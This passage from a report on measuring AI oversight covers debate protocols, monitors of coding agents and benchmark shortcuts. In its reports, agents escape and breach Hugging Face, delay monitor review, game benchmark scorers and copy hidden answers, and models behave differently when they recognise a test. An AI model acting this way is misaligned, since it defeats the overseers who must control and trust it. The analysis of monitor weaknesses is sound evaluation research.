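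The evaluator runs the protocol twice on a question with one true and one false answer. In one run the AI argues for the true answer, and in the other it argues for the false one. After each run, the overseer, whom this literature calls the judge, states how likely it thinks the AI's answer is to be correct. Then

agent score difference = ln(p_true) − ln(p_false)

where p_true is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing the AI argue for it, and p_false is the probability it gives the false answer after hearing the AI argue for that. If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is ln(0.8) − ln(0.6), or about 0.29. The two probabilities can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate runs. A positive score means that telling the truth pays better, and a negative one means that lying does.

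Earlier experiments on debate scored protocols by judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge ends up with the right answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that this can reward a protocol with no oversight, such as one in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so the judge would be right just as often. But the judge would believe the AI with probability 1 whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one, so the agent score difference is ln(1) − ln(1), or zero.

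They also object to the baselines used to evaluate debate. A judge who has seen a debate may be more accurate than one who answers alone simply because the debate provides more information. Researchers had often compared debate with consultancy instead, in which the judge questions one adviser, who argues for a randomly assigned answer. Debate will usually look better in that comparison, because half the time the consultancy judge hears only the case for the wrong answer.

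The agent score difference is equivalent to a measure of the judge's accuracy when two identical debaters make their arguments at the same time, because the judge sees the same debate whichever one is called "the AI". In other protocols, the judge's accuracy, unlike the agent score difference, depends on how often the AI chooses to lie.

Logarithms cause trouble when a probability is zero, so the researchers used another version for their results, based on squared errors. Their formula simplifies to twice the difference between the two probabilities, 2 × (p_true − p_false), which runs from −2 to 2. The example above would score 0.4. They tested four kinds of protocol on 100 school mathematics problems:

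| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| The judge answers alone, and the AI scores by agreeing | 1.24 |
| The judge reads one argument from the AI | 1.23 |
| The judge questions an adviser (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Questioning the adviser seems to have made the judge much easier to mislead. Debate scored highest, but its lead over a judge working alone was less than 0.2 on a scale four points wide. The experiment used one judge model, GPT-4o mini, and five versions of the AI based on three models from 2024, so the ranking may not hold for stronger models or harder questions. Debate scores were higher when the AI was more persuasive. This is encouraging, but five versions are too few to establish a trend.

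The method has to simulate dishonesty by telling a model which answer to defend, but a model that lies for its own reasons might be more convincing. The method also works only where the evaluator knows the true answer, and oversight may be harder on questions where nobody knows it.

An average over questions can hide rare failures. If a protocol scored 1.4 on 99 questions and −2 on the last, its average would be about 1.37, close to the debate results in the table. On that last question, the judge would be certain to believe a lie and reject the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work should also look at a protocol's worst scores, because a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past oversight could let an AI copy itself out of the developer's control.

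## Making results comparable across papers

The misuse benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, OpenAI's figures on its coding agents and the four oversight games of Engels and colleagues all concern how well a monitor or overseer works. Readers would need the same details about all three to say which did best, but many of these details are missing.

### Three results side by side

A dash marks something that the published result leaves out:

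| Result | Unit | False-positive limit | Source of the threshold | Reviewer | Usefulness baseline | Red-team effort | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues | Run, with a harm window | 10% of harmless runs | Test data, plus a held-out check | — | — | Fixed attacks that don't adapt to the monitor | Bootstrap intervals |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Runs monitored and alerts raised | — | — | Staff | — | — | — |
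| Engels and colleagues | Game | — | Rules of each game | — | — | Models told to deceive, one try per game | — |

Eleven of the 21 cells are empty. None of the three results has a usefulness baseline, so readers can't tell how much honest work would be lost under any of these overseers. Some of the filled cells are also incomplete. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor read sessions after they ended and sent suspicious ones to people, but OpenAI has not published how often those people recognise a real problem.

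The headline numbers measure different things. On decomposition attacks, the benchmark's best monitor has a catch rate of 95.6%. OpenAI's monitor raised moderate alerts on at most 0.01% of runs, which puts an upper limit on its rate of false alarms at that level but doesn't measure its misses. The 51.7% for Debate is an estimated win probability in a game where guessing wins half the time. Debate results also depend on the question set. More capable judges did better on TruthfulQA, which the main results come from, but hardly any better on BoolQ.

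Readers can't fill these gaps by calculation. To compare the benchmark's monitors with OpenAI's, a reader would need their catch rates at a false-positive rate of about 0.01%. The decomposition half of the benchmark has only 583 harmless runs, so the smallest nonzero false-positive rate it can record is 0.17%, about 17 times the rate needed. Every one of the games contains an adversary, so none of them measures false alarms.

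Older safety limits are stated per unit of time. Engels and colleagues cite US limits of 1 in 100,000 per hour for aircraft fatalities and 1 in 10,000 per year for damage to a nuclear reactor's core. To turn a win rate per game into a risk per year, someone would have to estimate how many such games occur in a year of AI use.

OpenAI has since released more detail, but it fills few of the empty cells. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, covers the company's October 2026 description of an expanded monitoring system and notes that the description contains no detection rates. OpenAI replayed the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the replay, the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging, but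 OpenAI had expanded the monitoring because of that incident, so the replay is much like testing a monitor on its own training data. The replay also gives no false-positive rate.

In another of OpenAI's tests, monitors running on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than monitors running on two sibling models. OpenAI acknowledges that it optimised the instructions for Sol, which explains part of the lead. A fair comparison gives each monitor the same amount of tuning.

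Outside testers found problems that a catch rate on monitored runs would not show. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used before the expansion. They found that about 10% of the coding traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The monitor also ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could delay review by continuing to act. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses.

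OpenAI now collects data that could fill part of its row. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, most activity goes through a cheap first screen, and OpenAI sends a random 5% of what the screen doesn't flag for further review. Suppose the later reviews confirm 800 real cases among the flagged items and ten in the random sample. The screen has then missed about 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 cases, so its catch rate is about 800 ÷ 1,000, or 80%. This estimate would exclude any cases that the later reviews also miss, as well as OpenAI's internal coding traffic, which skips the first screen.

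### Fixed operating points in speech and biometrics

Speech researchers dealt with the same problem in the 1990s. A speaker recognition system decides whether a recording contains a particular person's voice, and like a monitor it can miss its target or raise a false alarm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives every laboratory the same recordings, keeps the answers secret, and scores the results with a detection cost function:

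cost = M × π × miss rate + F × (1 − π) × false-positive rate

M is the penalty for a miss, F is the penalty for a false alarm, and the prior, π, is the assumed share of recordings that contain the target person. For more than a decade, until 2008, NIST set M to 10, F to 1 and π to 1%. Because the prior is fixed, a laboratory's score doesn't change if the test contains more recordings of that person.

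NIST then divides by the cost of the better of two systems that ignore the recording. Always answering "no" costs 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and always answering "yes" costs 0.99, so it divides by 0.1:

normalised cost = miss rate + 9.9 × false-positive rate

A perfect system scores 0, and a score of 1 is no better than always answering "no". In 2010 NIST changed the settings for its main test to M = 1, F = 1 and π = 0.1%, which raises the multiplier from 9.9 to 999. The two versions give very different scores for the firm's monitor:

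| Threshold | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Cost, settings until 2008 | Cost, 2010 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.2% | 0.62 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 42% | 0.6% | 0.48 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 30% | 1.1% | 0.41 | 11.3 |
| 7 | 20% | 2% | 0.40 | 20.2 |
| 6 | 14% | 4.5% | 0.59 | 45.1 |

The firm's threshold of 7 is the best choice under the older settings, but under the 2010 settings the firm would do better to switch the monitor off. Both results are correct given each setting's assumptions about how common targets are and how bad each error is. If one in 10,000 of the firm's runs is an attack, using the older settings amounts to treating a missed attack as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. In 2012 NIST began averaging the costs at two priors, partly to make the score more stable.

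The cost function gave laboratories a single agreed target. It also let NIST separate a system's ability to tell voices apart from its choice of threshold. The "actual" cost uses the threshold the laboratory committed to in advance, and the "minimum" cost uses the best threshold in hindsight. If the firm had committed to a threshold of 6, its actual cost would be 0.59 and its minimum cost 0.40. Papers on AI monitors that choose the threshold on test data report something like the minimum cost.

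A single cost doesn't show how much comes from missed attacks and how much from false alarms. The firm's monitor has a cost of 0.398 at a threshold of 7. A monitor that never raised a false alarm but missed 39.8% of attacks would have the same cost. A firm with two reviewers might prefer the second monitor, while a firm with 200 might prefer the first.

The NIST evaluations also popularised the "rule of 30", a rule of thumb for sample size. With at least 30 errors of a given type, an evaluator can be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one, in relative terms. The firm's test has 200 false alarms but only 20 misses, which is too few for its miss rate to meet the rule.

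Biometrics researchers usually fix one error rate and report the other. A face recognition test might set the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts, at 0.1% and report how often the system rejects the right person. In a series of US government tests, the lowest false rejection rate at that setting fell from 79% in 1993 to 54% in 1997, 20% in 2002 and 1% in 2006. No series of results on AI monitors covers a comparable period at a constant false-positive rate.

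Most papers on AI monitors fix the false alarm rate and measure how many attacks the monitor misses, because review time is the constraint. Biometrics researchers instead fix the false match rate, because a false match at a border lets an impostor through, and measure how often legitimate travelers are rejected. A regulator might prefer the biometric approach. If it required the firm to catch 95% of attacks, the firm would have to use a threshold of 4 and review 1,900 false alarms a day.

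The biometric rule had three limitations. Better photographs accounted for part of the improvement up to 2006, so the series doesn't measure algorithms alone. A single false match rate can also average over groups with very different rates. In 2019 NIST found that, at one threshold, many algorithms' false match rates differed between demographic groups by a factor of ten or more, and sometimes by more than 100. A monitor could similarly have a 2% false-positive rate overall and a 20% rate on security work. Finally, the standard tests compare photographs of people who aren't trying to impersonate each other, so a false match rate of 0.1% doesn't show how often a system would accept an impostor in a mask. Researchers measure that separately.

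### Shortcuts that inflate scores

A shared operating point doesn't help if systems can score well without the ability being tested. Suppose one model wrote all of the firm's staged attacks and began every message with the same phrase. A monitor could catch every staged attack by looking for that phrase, but it would then catch no attacks in real use. A test set is valid only if systems can't pass it by using a shortcut like this.

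In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 runs from 15 AI agent benchmarks for shortcuts. The tasks included repairing software and researching questions on the web. For each run, the researchers kept the test's rules, a record of the agent's actions, the work it submitted and its score. A language model then looked for evidence that a shortcut was within the agent's reach, that the agent used it, and that the agent received credit for the result. The researchers' software checked that the evidence the model cited was in the records. A run did not count as using a shortcut if the agent opened a hidden answer file but made no use of it.

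Where they had a fair score for comparison, Shao and colleagues calculated the inflation:

inflation = score with the shortcut − score without it

They could do this for five cases, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Shortcut | Inflation |
|---|---|
| An empty submission received full credit | 1.00 |
| The scoring process had a loophole | 0.859 |
| Feedback from the scorer revealed the hidden answer | 0.835 |
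| The order of the variables gave away which ones caused which | 0.621 |
| The agent found and copied the paper behind the question | 0.447 |

The comparison scores came from several sources. Shao and colleagues rescored the first case with a check for invalid submissions. The loophole and the feedback case come from another benchmark, whose designers had published scores with and without the shortcut. The researchers built the variable-order case themselves as a probe, and the shortcut raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. For the copied papers, they compared runs that closely matched the source, which averaged 0.850, with the rest, which averaged 0.403. If the agents that didn't copy were also weaker for other reasons, copying explains only part of that gap.

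The range of 0.45 to 1.00 therefore describes how much a shortcut *can* inflate a score. It can't serve as a typical correction, because the five cases with a usable comparison are not a representative sample of benchmarks.

The frequency of shortcuts varied widely across test suites. On Frontier Science, a set of scientific problems, 494 of 960 attempts passed, and the audit found that 331 of those passes had a misleading score. That is 67% of passes but about a third of all attempts, so readers need to know the denominator. On five other test suites, the audit found no misleading scores in 820 runs.

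On 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science runs, the audit caught 29 of 38 copied answers and wrongly flagged two of 12 genuine ones. Its precision of 94% looks high because copying was so common in that sample. Its false-positive rate was 17%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 45%, though the 820 clean results suggest that the rate is much lower on other kinds of task.

Evaluators of monitors can test for shortcuts by running a monitor that sees only something irrelevant, such as the length of each run. If it catches 30% of attacks at a 2% false-positive rate, length alone distinguishes too many attacks from harmless runs in the test set. Evaluators can also remove a suspected clue from the attacks, or add it to the harmless runs, and measure the catch rate again. If the rate falls from 80% to 50%, the clue accounted for 30 percentage points.

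### Choices that aid comparison and choices that hide weakness

Raw scores are the most useful thing a paper can release, because readers can apply their own threshold to them. Pramod and colleagues stored the score for every message and plan to publish them all with the benchmark. A reader with a 2% limit could then calculate catch rates that the paper doesn't report, without rerunning any model. Avoiding reruns matters most for models accessed through a company's servers, since their answers can change from one run to the next. However, readers can't use raw scores to add a missing reviewer or a stronger red team.

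Testing monitors on the same harmless traffic also helps, because a false-positive rate depends on the mix of work. If a monitor flags 10% of security audits and 0.5% of everything else, a company where audits make up a tenth of the work would report a rate of 1.45%, while one where they make up three-tenths would report 3.35%. Companies rarely release their own traffic, but each could also run its monitor on the same public set and report both rates.

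A paper that reports results at only one lenient operating point can lead readers to choose the wrong monitor. In the earlier AUC example, the rival monitor beats the firm's own at a 10% false-positive rate but does much worse at 2%. If a paper reported results at both rates, and perhaps at 0.1% and 1% as well, firms with different audit budgets could each choose the monitor that suits them.

Exclusions can also change a comparison. Engels and colleagues left Claude 3.5 Haiku out of their wargames because it refused to play. Counting each refusal as a win for the overseer instead would have made the overseers look better.

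A fixed set of attacks makes monitors easy to compare, but it doesn't test how they would hold up against a determined attacker, as Pramod and colleagues acknowledge of their own benchmark. A red team that improves over time tests this better, but its results are harder to compare from one year to the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models continuously trying to break out of the systems that contain them. If such a team succeeded more often this year than last, either the defences got worse or the attackers got better. Running last year's attacks alongside the new ones would help to show which.

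Two other common choices make a protocol look better than it is. One is choosing the threshold on the test data, which gives the equivalent of NIST's minimum cost, a figure no user can count on achieving. The other is simulating a reviewer who never errs, which counts every flagged attack as prevented. A paper can report these optimistic figures if it also reports the realistic ones. Stating the limit on attempts is just as important, because an attack success rate means little without it.

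### A reporting sheet

A one-page sheet can hold the details that readers need. Here it describes an invented study of a monitor for coding agents:

| Item | Entry for the invented study |
|---|---|
| Unit and catch | One run; a catch is a flag before the harmful command executes |
| Harmless traffic | 5,000 ordinary coding runs, 8% of them security work |
| Attacks | 200: five attempts at each of 40 goals |
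| Exclusions | 11 runs that crashed |
| Source of the threshold | 2,000 of the harmless runs; the other 3,000 only for measurement |
| Catch rate at a 0.1% limit | 32% (interval 23% to 41%); actual false-positive rate 0.2% |
| Catch rate at a 1% limit | 65% (55% to 74%); actual false-positive rate 1.2% |
| Catch rate at a 5% limit | 85% (77% to 91%); actual false-positive rate 4.7% |
| Reviewer | Trained staff; recognised 30 of 40 flagged attacks |
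| Usefulness | 72% of honest tasks completed; 74% with no protocol, 55% with an older trusted model |
| Red team | Three people, 40 hours each; they knew the monitor's instructions but not its scores |
| Success over repeated attempts | At a 1% limit, at least one of five attempts went unflagged for 29 of 40 goals |
| Shortcut check | A monitor that saw only run length caught 2% of attacks at a 1% limit |
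| Uncertainty | 95% intervals from resampling whole goals |
| Raw scores | Released for all runs |

An abstract for this study might claim that the monitor catches 85% of attacks. The imaginary firm would see from the sheet that it can't use that result, because a false-positive rate of 4.7% means 470 false alarms a day and the firm can handle only 200. At the 1% limit, the firm would get about 120 false alarms a day and the monitor would catch 65% of attacks. If the firm's reviewers also recognise three-quarters of the flagged attacks, the firm would stop about 49% of all attacks.

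An attacker who could try five times would get past the monitor on nearly three-quarters of the goals, so the firm should stop an agent after its first confirmed attack. The protocol itself reduces useful work only slightly. On a scale where the older model is 0% and the unprotected agent is 100%, it scores (72 − 55) ÷ (74 − 55), or 89%.

The sheet also shows where the study is weak. At the 0.1% limit, the actual false-positive rate was twice the target, which is unsurprising when only two of the 2,000 calibration runs can exceed the threshold. The recognition rate comes from only 40 cases and could be from about 60% to 86%. An empty row would also show readers that nobody had tested a reviewer.

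### Tuning to the standard

One objection to a fixed standard is that developers will tune their systems to it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people treat it as a target. If every paper reported the catch rate at 1%, developers could improve their monitors at that point and neglect the rest of the curve. Monitors would also learn to recognise the attacks if every paper used the same ones.

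Published results can be inflated even when nobody cheats. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a monitor on the same 100 attacks and publishes the best result. If every version truly catches 80% of attacks and their errors are independent, the best one will appear to catch about 87%. Feedback from the scorer can inflate results even more. Shao and colleagues found an inflation of 0.835.

Tests also become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that test environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

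The sheet standardises what a paper reports but leaves the red team free to use new attacks, so a developer can't do well on all of its rows by memorising a test set. Tuning a monitor for three operating points, with thresholds set on separate data, also comes much closer to improving it overall than tuning it for a single point. A developer could still game the results to some extent, for example by hiring a weak red team, but readers would see how many people it had and how long they worked.

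Researchers can also tune their results when there is no common format. They can choose the false-positive limit, judge and number of attempts that make their system look good, and readers can't see the results under other choices. A common format at least makes this harder.

Evaluators can also protect a shared test by keeping the answers secret, as NIST does, or by limiting how often a team may see its score. Shao and colleagues recommend repeating the search for shortcuts whenever the tasks, agents or scoring change. This is because a stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier ones missed, and new tasks may contain the old shortcut.

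Some evidence suggests that an imperfect test can still rank systems. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so the test underestimated how often they would do so. But models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use. OpenAI was studying the behavior of its own models, and the result may not carry over to monitors, especially those that developers have tuned to the test.

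A standard can also be precise but useless. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining a harmful reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus". Laboratories could measure this accurately and compare their results, but they would learn nothing about safety. The people who maintain a standard therefore have to keep checking it against real incidents and replace the parts that no longer predict them. They can keep new results comparable with earlier ones by running the old and new versions side by side for a year.
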